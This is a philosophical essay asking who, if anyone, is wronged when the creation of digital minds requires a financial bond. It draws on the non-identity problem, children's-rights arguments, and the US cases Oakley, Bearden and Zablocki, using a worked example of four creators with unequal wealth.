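# Who is wronged when only the wealthy may create new minds

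## The proposed bond for creating digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter for its own sake, as a person's or an animal's do. Researchers disagree about what an AI system would need to count as one, and so about whether any exist yet. If digital minds arrive, there may be many of them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

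Someone will then have to decide who may create digital minds, and how many. Some proposals would let a person create a new mind only after showing, or depositing, a set amount of money to support it. Such a rule is a wealth requirement, and the sum the creator sets aside is a bond. A wealth requirement is attractive because every new mind would start life with money behind it. The drawback is that it leaves the power to create minds with people who are already rich. Many people find that objectionable, but it is much less clear on whose behalf they object.

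Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, arrive at the bond through a thought experiment. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They think human societies would probably change the law to limit how fast anyone could reproduce. Without a limit, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt if even some people used the reactor to have enormous numbers of children they could not support. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs before creating them, or the state might issue reproductive permits under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people would accept such rules for humans with reactors, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, who actually could reproduce that fast.

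Shulman and Bostrom discuss babies because they want arrangements for digital minds to pass a test of non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. A rule for machines looks more like a response to circumstances than like prejudice if people would also impose it on themselves, were they able to reproduce as machines do. It follows that the "prospective parents" under a bond could include digital minds that want to copy themselves.

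Shulman and Bostrom give the proposal half a sentence. They do not say how large the bond would be or who would hold the money, and they do not discuss people who cannot pay. They would not want elections to go to whoever can afford the most voting copies, but they raise no similar concern about money's influence on reproduction itself.

Unlike a quota, a bond puts a price on each new mind without limiting the total number, so a creator with ten times the money can create ten times as many minds. A quota limits the total but doesn't determine who gets the permits, which the state could distribute equally or by lottery. It becomes a wealth requirement too only if people can buy permits, as they can when licences are tradable.

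### Why anyone would limit creation

The case for a limit starts from how easily software reproduces. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and almost at once, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant. The supply of hardware can also grow quickly, as long as what it produces covers the cost of making it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that digital populations could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in several centuries.

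Hanson (1994) worked through much of this a quarter of a century earlier in *If Uploads Come First*. Uploads are software models of particular human brains. If copying is fast and cheap, and enough uploads want copies and can pay for them, the population can grow much faster than its total wealth, so wealth per copy falls. Not every upload has to want copies. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer willing to copy herself as long as each copy could earn enough to find life worth living. A few such lawyers would push the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them would accept, and copies of the lawyer who accepted it might then make up a large share of the profession.

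A copy of Hanson's lawyer might begin life with an endowment from the original, but it might also begin in debt for the price of its own brain and body and still judge its life worth living. Such borrowing lets people without savings create minds. A bond would prevent this, at least if the creator must put down real money and cannot charge the cost to the new mind. The wealth requirement therefore takes away an option that poorer creators would have in an unregulated market, although that market would not be equal either. Hardware costs money, and Hanson expects lenders to favour the few candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay.

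Hanson advised taxing uploads and their copies rather than forbidding them, and paying the proceeds to whoever would otherwise lose out. A footnote adds that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. The same may be true of a bond. Shulman and Bostrom note that mass production of digital minds could drive wages down towards the cost of running a machine. Many of the people who could not afford a bond would then be digital minds themselves.

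The second reason concerns the welfare system. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken most of the jobs, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to divide the money, both bad for humans. Equal payments would have to shrink below what a human needs to stay alive. Payments based on how much each recipient would benefit would go to minds that are cheap to run, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

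Shulman explains the mechanism in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If a fixed share of the world's yearly income from natural resources were divided evenly among 10 billion humans, they would all be very rich. If a trillion AIs then received equal claims, each share would drop to about a hundredth of what it was. Shares would keep falling because some AIs would spend their income on making more of themselves, and these AIs would become a growing part of the population. An AI that makes 1,000 offspring, each of which makes 1,000 more, has over a million descendants after two rounds, all of them eligible for payments. The decline would stop only when the basic income had fallen to the running cost of the cheapest mind that can claim it. Shulman thinks this could happen almost instantaneously.

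Because humans reproduce slowly, this problem is distant for them. With digital minds, a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run, according to *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of claims put forward "very tentatively". Shulman also mentions protecting humans by giving everyone now alive a pension or an endowment that no later government can tax away. Unlike a bond, this would do nothing for a new mind whose creator has no money.

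The last reason is about the creators' motives. Most human parents love their children, and the law relies on this more than it explicitly states. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the usual parental instincts may be missing when the creator is a profit-oriented firm or a state, and conclude that regulation must prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of bad treatment or how they are made. The essay *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that developers may not even recognise that what they have made deserves moral consideration. It starts from the premise that anyone who creates a being that matters for its own sake takes on duties of support, as a parent does, and that the law may enforce those duties when the creator neglects them. It also notes that copying digital minds will be cheap but protecting them will not necessarily be,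 so the state's capacity to protect them sets a separate limit on their number.

Some of these reasons support a bond better than others. The threat to the basic income supports it best, since a mind whose costs are already covered needs no public money. The worry about motives supports it only in part. A deposit ensures that there is money for a mind's needs, but it does not stop a rich creator from being cruel, and a firm that cares nothing for the minds it makes may find the deposit easier to raise than a devoted couple would. A bond also slows rapid copying only while it is expensive relative to creators' wealth. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of keeping a digital mind to fall far below the cost of keeping a human. If the bond falls too, nearly everyone might be able to afford one mind, and the rich might be able to afford millions.

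These reasons also don't settle who should be prevented from creating new minds. Bostrom and Shulman themselves compare limits on the reproductive freedom of very capable AIs to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. A bond would instead restrict the people with the least money. An equal quota would be a closer parallel, and it would also protect the basic income if taxes paid for each new mind's upkeep. Someone can therefore accept everything so far about the need for limits and still object to a wealth requirement.

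### Who might have a complaint

The bond may wrong would-be creators who cannot afford it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that limits on the reproduction of digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if a government applied them to humans, and a limit that exempts the rich seems worse in at least one respect. The strength of this objection may depend on who the creator is. A footnote in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* cites work arguing that some of the moral grounds for human reproductive rights do not extend to AI developers. On this view, a company that wants to create ten thousand digital accountants has a weaker claim than a couple who want a child.

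The minds that are never created might also be wronged. If Cal could have afforded a bond, some particular mind might have had a good life, but now it will not. The last group that might be wronged is existing beings whose votes count for less once wealthy creators have filled the electorate with copies who vote the same way.

Sorting out these candidates takes a handful of terms from moral philosophy, all of them in everyday use but with narrower meanings here.

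To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the example of someone who buries glass in a wood where a neighbour's child may later tread on it. Without the glass, the child's foot would not have been injured. Whether a law harms someone can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Cal might be worse off under a wealth requirement than under equal permits, but better off than under a complete ban that Cal also had to pay to enforce. Some philosophers use a broader notion of harm that requires no comparison, but here "harm" on its own means the comparative kind.

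To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to that particular individual. Wronging someone often harms them too, but not always. In a case that the Stanford entry takes from James Woodward, an airline's ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes and everyone on board dies. The agent has wronged Smith, even though the refusal saved Smith's life.

If someone wrongs you, you have a complaint, which is an objection of your own to how they treated you. If you promise to drive a friend to the station and then stay in bed, a neighbour may think badly of you, but only the friend can say "you owed it to me". One influential account of what makes a complaint good is contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which ties right and wrong to what people can justify to one another. As Katz sets it out, you wrong a particular person if you treat them in a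 way that you could not justify to them on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Katz argues that the relevant reasons are those of the actual agent and of the actual person who results from the agent's action. A mind that nobody ever creates seems to fall outside that description, although not every theory of wronging is contractualist.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular individual, and an act can be wrong only if it wrongs some particular individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If a couple decide against having another child who would have been happy, the decision is worse for nobody (leaving aside the couple and their relatives), so on this view there is nothing wrong with it. Most people find that conclusion sensible, but the view also has implications that are harder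 to accept. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict person-affecting view would leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They expect most people to prefer a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

The non-identity problem explains that odd result about the climate. Some acts decide who will exist, and such an act seems unable to make those people worse off so long as their lives are worth living. Parfit's case is a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child now, although she is too young to give it a good start. It seems obvious that she should wait, but it is hard to say whom she makes worse off by not waiting. If she waits several years, a different egg cell will produce a different child, so the child she has now could not have had the better start. That child has a life worth living,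 and the only alternative for it was never to exist. Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it changes when people meet and conceive, and therefore who is born.

Some philosophers answer that a child like hers has a complaint even though it is no worse off. Others appeal to an impersonal reason, which is a reason to prefer one outcome that does not depend on that outcome being better for anyone in particular. Parfit's example is a community that uses up its resources. For about two centuries, life is slightly better than it would have been under conservation. After that it is much worse, but the people living then would never have existed if the community had conserved, so the choice does not make them worse off. Parfit thought the great drop in the quality of life must still count against the choice. If he was right, a policy can be objectionable even if it harms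 or wrongs no one.

Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, is the usual example of a theory based on impersonal reasons. It easily explains why the girl should wait. It also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is a practical worry for digital minds because the technology makes it possible to create vast numbers of them cheaply. Anyone who objects to the wealth requirement on impersonal grounds has to specify those grounds and accept their other implications.

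These distinctions suggest three questions about anyone who might be wronged: whether they exist whichever rule society chooses, whether they are worse off under this one, and whether it denies them something they were owed. Someone for whom the first two answers are yes is harmed but not necessarily wronged, because many harms break no duty. A café that loses its customers to a better one, for example, has no claim against its rival. Smith shows that people can be denied something they are owed without being made worse off. For the girl's child, the answer to the first question is no. The child exists only if she does not wait, so there is no other life to compare with the one it has.

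The question about existence is in one respect harder to answer for digital minds. A human being could hardly have come from a different egg and sperm, or been conceived a year later, but someone could plausibly run the same stored program next month instead of today, or on another owner's machine. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. A case in which the identities are fixed from the start helps keep these puzzles apart from the question of fairness.

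### Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee

Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee are the only four people in a society, and they all want to create digital minds. All four exist whichever rule the society adopts. A bond costs 100 and covers everything one new mind needs. Ada has 1,300, Ben has 150, and Cal and Dee have 60 each.

Under the wealth requirement, each creator must post bonds out of their own money. Nobody may borrow or pool funds, so Cal and Dee cannot combine their 120 to create one mind. Ada creates eleven minds, although she could afford thirteen. Ben creates one, and Cal and Dee create none.

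The alternative is a rule of equal shares. Each of the four creates three minds, and a tax on all four pays for the bonds. Both rules yield twelve minds, bonds totalling 1,200, and equally good lives.

Four of the minds exist under both rules: three of Ada's and one of Ben's. Ada's other eight exist only under the wealth requirement. Eight different minds exist only under equal shares: two more of Ben's, three of Cal's and three of Dee's.

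| Creator | Money | Minds under the wealth requirement | Minds under equal shares | Same minds under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,300 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 150 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cal | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dee | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,570 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The equal totals rule out some easy objections. Every mind has support under either rule, so nobody can complain that one rule produces neglected minds or drains the welfare system. The number of minds and the quality of their lives are also the same, so a theory based only on the sum or average of the new minds' well-being gives no reason to prefer either rule. The rules differ in who gets to create minds, which eight further minds come into existence, and who pays. Real policies would rarely match this closely. A society that let everyone create minds might well end up with more minds, or worse-funded ones, than a society that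 charged for it, and this would add reasons to favor one rule or the other.

How the tax is divided affects whether anyone is worse off. It cannot be the same amount for everyone, because each person would owe 300 and only Ada has that much. Even if the other three gave up all they had, they would raise 270, and Ada would still owe 930. If everyone instead pays the same proportion of their money, a little over 76 per cent, Ada pays about 994 and keeps 306, Ben keeps about 35, and Cal and Dee keep about 14 each. Under the wealth requirement, Ada would have kept 200 after posting eleven bonds, Ben would have kept 50, and Cal and Dee would have kept their full 60 each.

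So with a flat tax, the wealth requirement leaves Ada with less money than equal shares would, and Cal with more. Cal's only possible ground for claiming to be worse off under the requirement is the minds Cal doesn't get to create. Under equal shares, Cal would pay about 46 for three minds whose bonds cost 300. Losing that bargain is a real loss if Cal badly wants to create minds, but if Cal only mildly wants to, Cal might prefer to keep the 46. A more steeply graduated tax would make equal shares more favorable to Cal and Dee, at Ada's expense.

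## A mind created without enough money

The main defence of the bond is that it protects the minds people create. Its other uses, such as keeping a basic income affordable, benefit everyone else. If every creator must put down 100 first, no new mind has to live on less. But the rule does nothing for a mind whose creator has less than 100.

Suppose Cal ignores the wealth requirement and creates a mind called Eli with only 60 of the required 100. Eli cannot earn the rest and nobody else supplies it, so Eli's life is poor, though worth living. If the law had stopped Cal, Eli would not have existed, let alone had 100, so it is hard to see how the law could have been for Eli's benefit.

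Cal is in much the same position as the fourteen-year-old girl in *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984) who decides to have a child now. People tell her she will regret it, and she answers that this is her own affair. They then say that having her child now will be worse for him. Parfit points out that "her child" has two senses. It can mean whichever child she ends up having, and a later child would get a better start. Once she has a son, though, the words naturally refer to him, and her decision was not worse for him. Parfit compares a general who makes sure his side always wins by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A bond can improve the lot of "the minds people create" in a similar way, raising the average because the poorly funded minds never exist.

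Parfit also discusses a real letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote in, furious. His mother had been fourteen when she had him. They had both struggled at first, but he now enjoyed his life, and he resented the idea that the world would have been better without him. Parfit thinks the politician was implying exactly that, and was right. He bases this on the better start the mother could have given another child by waiting, not on what she did to her son.

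That explanation may not fit Cal, who might be unable to create a better-funded mind instead. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, describes two women who differ in this respect. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no effect until it kills them at forty. Clare would have such a child if she conceived now, but in two months she could conceive a different child who would live to eighty. Parfit expects most people to think that Clare ought to wait and that Sarah may go ahead. Cal is like Sarah if Cal will never have more than 60, and like Clare if Cal could save another 40 and then create a different mind.

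With digital minds, Cal might also be able to keep Eli's program and run it later with the full 100. Waiting would then make Eli better off, and there would be no non-identity problem. So the defence from protection works well against impatient creators, who could pay if they waited, but least well against the permanently poor, whom a wealth requirement shuts out.

Opponents of the rule face a similar difficulty, since a mind that the rule keeps from existing is not worse off either. Anyone who dismisses Eli's complaint because Eli has lost nothing will struggle to complain on behalf of the minds the rule prevents.

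In *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, Magnusson (2019) traces the puzzle to three assumptions that are hard to hold together: that the girl's act is objectionable, that an objectionable act must wrong a particular person, and that an act wrongs a person only if it makes that person worse off. Parfit rejects the second assumption. The bond's defenders have to reject the third to say that the bond protects Eli in particular.

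### Lives that are not worth living

The protection is clear where a shortage of money would make a life worse than no life at all. Parfit's example is Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Never existing would not have been better for Sam, because there would have been no Sam for it to be better for. But Parfit says that fifty years of suffering would be intrinsically bad for Sam, without any comparison to never existing. He calls this an existential harm, a broader notion than making someone worse off.

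Few people in this debate defend creating such a life. The philosopher David Wasserman thinks standards like Magnusson's ask too much of parents, but he accepts that people should not have a child if they cannot give it a life worth living, even through no fault of their own.

The size of the bond this justifies depends on what poverty does to a digital mind. The mind might stop running when the money runs out. Then 60 might buy Eli a good life that ends early, as the life of Sarah's child does. Or poverty might leave the mind on failing hardware, or with an owner who mistreats it, for decades. If the cheapest life worth living costs 30, this argument supports a bond of 30, and the other 70 needs a different argument. Cal could afford two bonds of 30.

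### Children who will have rights

Magnusson argues that every child has a right to be born into conditions that can meet its basic welfare interests throughout childhood. These include adequate health, food, shelter, parental care, and protection from neglect and abuse. Someone who knowingly creates a child whose basic interests will go unmet wrongs that child, even if its life is worth living and it could not have had a better one. Magnusson argues that this right follows from the rights people already think living children have, and so was not invented to solve the puzzle.

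Philosophers who accept such a minimum disagree about its level. Bonnie Steinbock requires a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, while David Archard requires a significant number of the rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Digital minds would need their own list. Suppose a decent minimum for a mind like Eli costs 100, so that 60 falls short. Magnusson's argument would not support a bond set above the minimum.

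Magnusson answers five objections. The first four question whether anyone in Eli's position could have a complaint, and the fifth is that the view is unfair to the poor.

*Nobody can identify the child in advance.* David Heyd argues that rights belong to identifiable individuals and cannot constrain a choice that settles who the individual will be. Magnusson replies that people hold rights because of the kind of being they are and how they stand to others. Smith, the passenger the airline turned away because of his race, had a right to equal treatment because he was a citizen, and Jones or Brown would have had the same right. Parents likewise know what any child will need. Cal may have more freedom than a parent, because a designer might choose the kind of mind as well as the individual. If Cal could design a mind whose needs really cost only 60, Cal would wrong nobody by Magnusson's standard.

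*The child does not exist yet.* Magnusson borrows a case from Joel Feinberg, in which a criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets it to go off in six years. The victims are five years old, so none of them existed when he planted it, but that does not excuse him. One objection is that those children were going to exist anyway, whereas Eli exists only because of Cal's choice. Magnusson answers by treating possible children as contingent future right-holders, who will have rights if someone creates them and will be wronged if they are created below the minimum. By holding back, Cal avoids creating an actual victim, rather than doing a favour to a merely possible Eli. This seems right to the extent that creating a mind is like making a promise, as James Woodward suggested. A person can have good reason not to make a promise they know they cannot keep, although nobody yet holds the promise.

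*The child would waive the right.* This is Parfit's own objection. If a man asks a woman to marry him, she does not violate his right to privacy by accepting, because he waives it with respect to her. The writer of the letter to *The Times* was glad to be alive and could have said "I waive this right" about his hard start, and Eli could do the same.

Magnusson first considers the idea that the child *would have* consented. A surgeon can presume that an unconscious patient would agree to be saved because the patient already has an interest in living, but before creation there is no one to have that interest. Even if we imagine Eli choosing in advance between a poor life and none, the choice resembles handing over money at gunpoint. Magnusson also rejects consent given *afterwards*. If a cult finds you unconscious and brainwashes you, knowing that you will later approve, your approval does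 not excuse them. Magnusson thinks existence itself tilts people towards approving of it, and the worry may be greater with digital minds, since a creator might be able to build in the gratitude. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) argues that endorsing your existence in retrospect shows at most that you are better off existing, which does not settle whether anyone wronged you.

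Still, the man who wrote to *The Times* had decades to think about his life, and it would be odd to tell him that his opinion of it doesn't matter. Perhaps a person can drop a complaint later, even though expecting them to drop it never justified the act. That would be enough for a defender of the bond, because legislators have to decide before anyone can forgive.

*The child has no legitimate complaint.* Suppose a surgeon amputates your trapped arm without your consent because you would otherwise die. The surgeon infringes your right over your body, yet you have nothing to complain of. Eli's position looks similar, since the only way to avoid the violation was not to exist. Magnusson sees two differences. You die if the surgeon does nothing, but nobody is deprived of anything if Cal does nothing. The surgeon also found you already trapped, while a creator puts the child in its position,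 more like a surgeon who crashed into your car in order to operate.

Cal did not choose to be poor, but did know about the 60. Magnusson also has a case like this, in which someone with a heart condition promises to help paint your house, knowing that the condition rules it out. They are not responsible for the condition, but they still wrong you by promising.

These replies make it plausible that Eli has a complaint, though the one about deprivation is open to dispute. By 2017 Parfit had come to believe that creating someone with a life worth living benefits them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If he was right, Cal gave Eli something good as well as something inadequate, and the two have to be weighed against each other.

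### Claims that belong to types of person

Rahul Kumar's answer draws on contractualism, Scanlon's theory of what people can justify to one another. According to *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024), Kumar holds that what we owe someone depends on a general description of them and their relation to us. For example, we can work out what employers owe employees without knowing who they are. Similarly, anyone in the position of a new mind could reasonably reject a principle that lets creators underfund it. Eli is in that position, so on Kumar's view Cal has wronged Eli.

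Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, accepts that this can show the act to be wrong but doubts that it shows the act wrongs the child. In Katz's main example, Wilma could take a pill daily for two months and then conceive a sighted boy, Rocks. She finds this inconvenient and conceives now, so she has a blind girl, Pebbles, who is happy to be alive. Katz compares this with a drunk driver who swerves along a road and just misses Bill. The driver breaks a principle that protects anyone on the road, so Bill can complain. Pebbles differs from Bill because she owes her whole life to the act, including her love of Mozart and her relationship with her mother. She might reasonably decide that this outweighs the blindness. Katz concludes that contractualism does not settle whether Wilma wronged her.

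Rivka Weinberg has argued that Pebbles should not count existence when weighing benefits against harms, because never existing deprives nobody of it. Katz replies that this is arbitrary, because Wilma caused the blindness only by causing Pebbles to exist. If Pebbles counts the blindness as a harm, she should also count the music as a benefit.

Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, asks what it could mean to say that "Wilma's child" has a right before Wilma conceives. It could mean that whichever child she has will have the right. Pebbles would then have a right that Wilma give proper weight to her interests, but Wilma did as well by Pebbles as she could have. "Wilma's child" could instead mean an abstract position that some child will fill, but a position has no interests and cannot hold rights. Kumar might say that Pebbles herself has a right concerning how Wilma fills the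 position. Boonin finds this as implausible as saying that Sue violates Bob's rights by reading another stranger's emails.

Martin's objection uses a choice between two treatment programmes that suit different patients. Programme A works better than B but costs more. Someone described only as "the future patient" does worse under B. But the people whom only B can treat want B, and a description that hides this fails to represent them. Martin thinks an adequate description of a future person should likewise mention that they would not otherwise have existed.

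Martin directs this at complaints that compare how a type of person would fare under different principles, and sets aside complaints about falling below a fixed level. Eli's best complaint is of the second kind, since it requires only that 60 is not enough, not that minds in general would do better under another rule. The difference also affects Boonin's argument. Even if Cal gave Eli's interests all the weight they deserved and handed over every penny, that would not fulfil Eli's right to a decent minimum, if Eli has one. Magnusson therefore needs little of Kumar's theory, and takes from it only the modest point that Cal need not know who Eli will be.

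Boonin's solution is to accept that Wilma does nothing wrong, however strange that sounds. Parfit reports that Boonin supports this by comparing cases in which a rich person declines to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Giving would be better, but many people think not giving is permissible. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This principle counts against Wilma, who could easily have had Rocks instead. It doesn't count against Cal if Cal is like Sarah, because creating no mind would be worse for Cal, and it isn't obvious that Eli's existence makes things go worse at all.

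Boonin describes a case closer to Cal's, in which Betty slightly prefers to have a child, and any child she has will be blind. He finds the claim that Betty acts wrongly far harder to believe than the claim that Wilma does not. Magnusson need not disagree, since a blind child can have all its basic interests met. But anyone who shares Boonin's reaction may wonder why a shortage of money should be different from blindness, if Eli is as glad to be alive as Betty's son.

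The bond could be justified even if Eli has no complaint. Katz notes that an impersonal objection might justify laws regulating doctors, although it would not let the child sue. A bond is also a regulation, so it might be justified without a victim. But it would need an impersonal reason, and it is hard to say what that would be if Eli's life is worth living and burdens nobody but Cal.

### Whether the poor may create

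If Eli does have a complaint, the conclusion for Cal is harsh. Magnusson quotes Wasserman's objection that any standard above a life worth living would condemn "parents of limited means and prospects", as well as parents in hostile or unstable places, for having children at all. Wasserman adds that excusing these parents does not remove the harshness. A wealth requirement goes further than the view Wasserman attacks, because it turns a moral judgement into a legal prohibition. Magnusson discusses when having a child is permissible and does not propose enforcement.

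One response is to make an exception for Cal. David DeGrazia holds that disadvantaged parents are "off the hook" when they fail to meet a child's basic need because of external circumstances rather than their own failings. Hurley and Weinberg offer some support for treating Cal gently, since they think negligence depends partly on whether the creator could easily have done better. If Ada, with 1,300, created a mind and gave it 60, she would be much more to blame than Cal. But an exception for Cal would still leave Eli with 60.

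Magnusson rejects the exception. He grants that it is regrettable when people cannot permissibly have children through no fault of their own, and that this may be a further reason to fix the injustices that put them in that position. But he denies that it is a reason to expect less for the children. Most people think that someone who cannot give a child a decent upbringing should not raise one, even if the cause is the person's own traumatic childhood. Society might owe that person help, but it would be odd to make them eligible to raise a child by deciding that children are entitled to less. By the same reasoning, poverty may reduce a parent's blame and give others a duty to help, but it does not affect whether the child has been wronged.

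This is a good answer to Wasserman, because children can have a right even if it is hard on parents. It is a weaker defence of the wealth requirement, because the comparison with upbringing fails in two ways. First, when a court moves a child from an unfit parent to a better one, the child gains from the parent's loss, but Eli gains nothing if Cal is stopped. Magnusson can say that preventing a wrong is enough, but there is still less to weigh against what Cal gives up. Second, nobody can simply give a person the ability to be a good parent, but anyone with 40 to spare can give Cal the missing money, and Ada still has 200 after posting eleven bonds.

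Magnusson's right is a right to certain conditions, whoever pays for them. If Ada or the taxpayers added 40, Cal could create Eli without wronging anyone. So the right supports a rule that every new mind must have 100 in funding. A wealth requirement also demands that the creator provide the whole 100, which needs a separate argument. Magnusson says that the right plausibly generates duties to assist people like Cal, but doesn't say who owes the assistance or how much.

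The obvious argument for making creators pay is that they chose to create. Ben never asked for Eli and may have plans for his 50. People generally expect parents to support their own children, and *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* expects the same of those who create digital minds. A second, practical argument is more pressing for digital minds than for human children. If society promised to make up every shortfall, Cal could spread the 60 over sixty minds at 1 each. Those minds would need 6,000 in total, but the whole society has 1,570.

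This justifies limiting the help Cal can claim, but not refusing all help. Suppose each person could claim a top-up for one mind. Cal and Dee would need 40 each, and Ada could pay the 80 and keep 120 after her eleven bonds. There would be fourteen minds instead of twelve, each backed by 100. Ada might fairly object to funding other people's projects. How much weight her objection deserves depends on how she came to have so much more than Cal, and on how important being able to create a mind is. It would be easier to justify asking her to help a couple who want a child than to help a firm that wants more accountants.

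The case for society paying becomes stronger once Eli exists. Before then, withholding the 40 is worse for nobody except Cal. Afterwards, it leaves Eli with 60 when Eli could have had 100, and the non-identity problem no longer applies. Magnusson similarly observes, in a note on the philosopher Melinda Roberts, that the fourteen-year-old girl could have her child and let better-placed parents raise him, so the puzzle arises only if we assume this won't happen. Eli's poverty likewise depends on assuming that nobody will add 40. The people who could add it can hardly treat their own refusal as a fixed fact about Cal's circumstances.

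A state that enforces the wealth requirement would face this problem as soon as someone broke the law. Fining Cal might take money that Eli needs. Leaving Eli with 60 to deter others would punish Eli for Cal's offence. If the state adds the missing 40, Cal gets a subsidy that Dee, who obeyed the law, did not. Collecting the full sum before creation avoids most of this, which is a good reason to require a bond, whoever contributes to it.

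Cal can therefore accept that Eli has a right to 100 and still object to the wealth requirement if others could cover the missing 40 at little cost but refuse. The objection is much weaker if nobody has 40 to spare. Cal's exclusion would still be regrettable in the way Magnusson describes, but it would be hard to say who had wronged Cal.

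## A father barred from having more children

The non-identity problem does not arise when asking who, if anyone, wronged Cal, because Cal exists under either rule. Nor did it arise for David Oakley, a Wisconsin father of nine whom a judge ordered in 1999 to have no more children unless he could show that he could support them all. In *State of Wisconsin v. David W. Oakley* (2001), the seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed about whether a state may stop people from having children because they lack money, a question that also matters for Cal.

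Oakley had his children with four women and owed more than $25,000 in child support. He pleaded no contest to three counts of intentionally refusing to pay, which is a felony in Wisconsin once it has gone on for 120 days. The prosecution wanted six years in prison. Judge Fred Hazlewood noted that Oakley could pay little support from prison, and sentenced him to three years there followed by five years on probation, with another eight years in prison if he broke the terms. One term barred him from having more children while on probation unless he showed the court that he was supporting the ones he had and could support another.

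### Refusing to pay and being unable to pay

Oakley argued that this took away his right to have children altogether, because he would probably never earn enough. Hazlewood had similarly told him at sentencing that he would struggle to make $25,000 or $30,000 a year and could not reasonably be expected to fully support nine children.

Four of the seven justices upheld the order. Justice Jon Wilcox wrote for the majority that someone on probation has less liberty than other citizens, and that a court may limit even a basic right if the limit is not too broad and is reasonably related to rehabilitation. He thought this limit was narrow enough because Oakley could meet it by making an effort. Wisconsin courts usually set child support as a percentage of income, so a parent can comply on any income. Prison would also have kept Oakley from having children.

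Justice Ann Walsh Bradley replied that the majority had upheld a different order from the one Hazlewood made. Hazlewood's order required Oakley to meet his children's needs, not just try to. A father who paid the required percentage of a $25,000 income would obey child support law but might still fall far short of meeting those needs. Bradley called the order a "credit check" on the right to have children, and said America had never rationed that right by wealth.

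The majority did not defend rationing by wealth, though. Justice William Bablitch wrote separately that the difference between refusing to pay and being unable to pay was decisive for him. If the case had been about ability to pay, he would "in all likelihood" have joined Bradley. Wilcox and Justice Patrick Crooks signed his opinion. Counting the three dissenters, six of the seven justices apparently opposed making parenthood depend on ability to pay, so the decision gives a wealth requirement much less support than it seems to. Cal's case is about ability to pay, since Cal has only 60 and has not refused to pay anybody.

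It was unclear how far Oakley had refused to pay child support. He asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to reconsider, and in the second *State v. David W. Oakley* (2001) it declined, repeating that the case was about unwillingness to pay. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson, one of the dissenters, agreed that the motion should fail but thought the majority had left out important facts. Exhibits in the record supported Oakley's claim that he had paid more than 70 per cent of his child support, and the state did not dispute his account of the payments. Any persistent refusal was limited to the four months in 1998 that the charges covered.

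When a man pays only 70 per cent, a court needs a good deal of evidence to tell whether he is unable or unwilling to pay the rest. A bond is easy to administer because it requires only a bank statement, but it turns away both Cal, who does not have 100, and a miser who has 1,000 and will not part with any of it, although only the miser could choose to pay. Elsewhere, American law draws this distinction more carefully. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may imprison people on probation who have the money for a fine and wilfully refuse to pay. The Court considered it "fundamentally unfair" to do the same automatically to people who have made every reasonable effort and still cannot pay.

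Cal has more in common with Redhail, a man who wanted to get married. Under a Wisconsin law, parents whom a court had ordered to support a child living elsewhere needed a judge's permission to marry. To get it, they had to prove that they had kept up their payments and that the child was not on public assistance or likely to be. Redhail had become a father while at school. A court ordered him to pay $109 a month, but he was out of work and penniless for more than two years and fell over $3,700 behind. His daughter would have needed public assistance even if he had paid in full. In *Zablocki v. Redhail* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional by eight votes to one.

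Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the majority that when parents could not pay, the law prevented them from marrying but got no money to the child. The state could already take support directly out of wages. The law also made no allowance for the chance that a new spouse's income would make the payments easier. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but would have let the state refuse a marriage licence to parents who could pay and chose not to. He objected that the law made no exception for people who could not pay.

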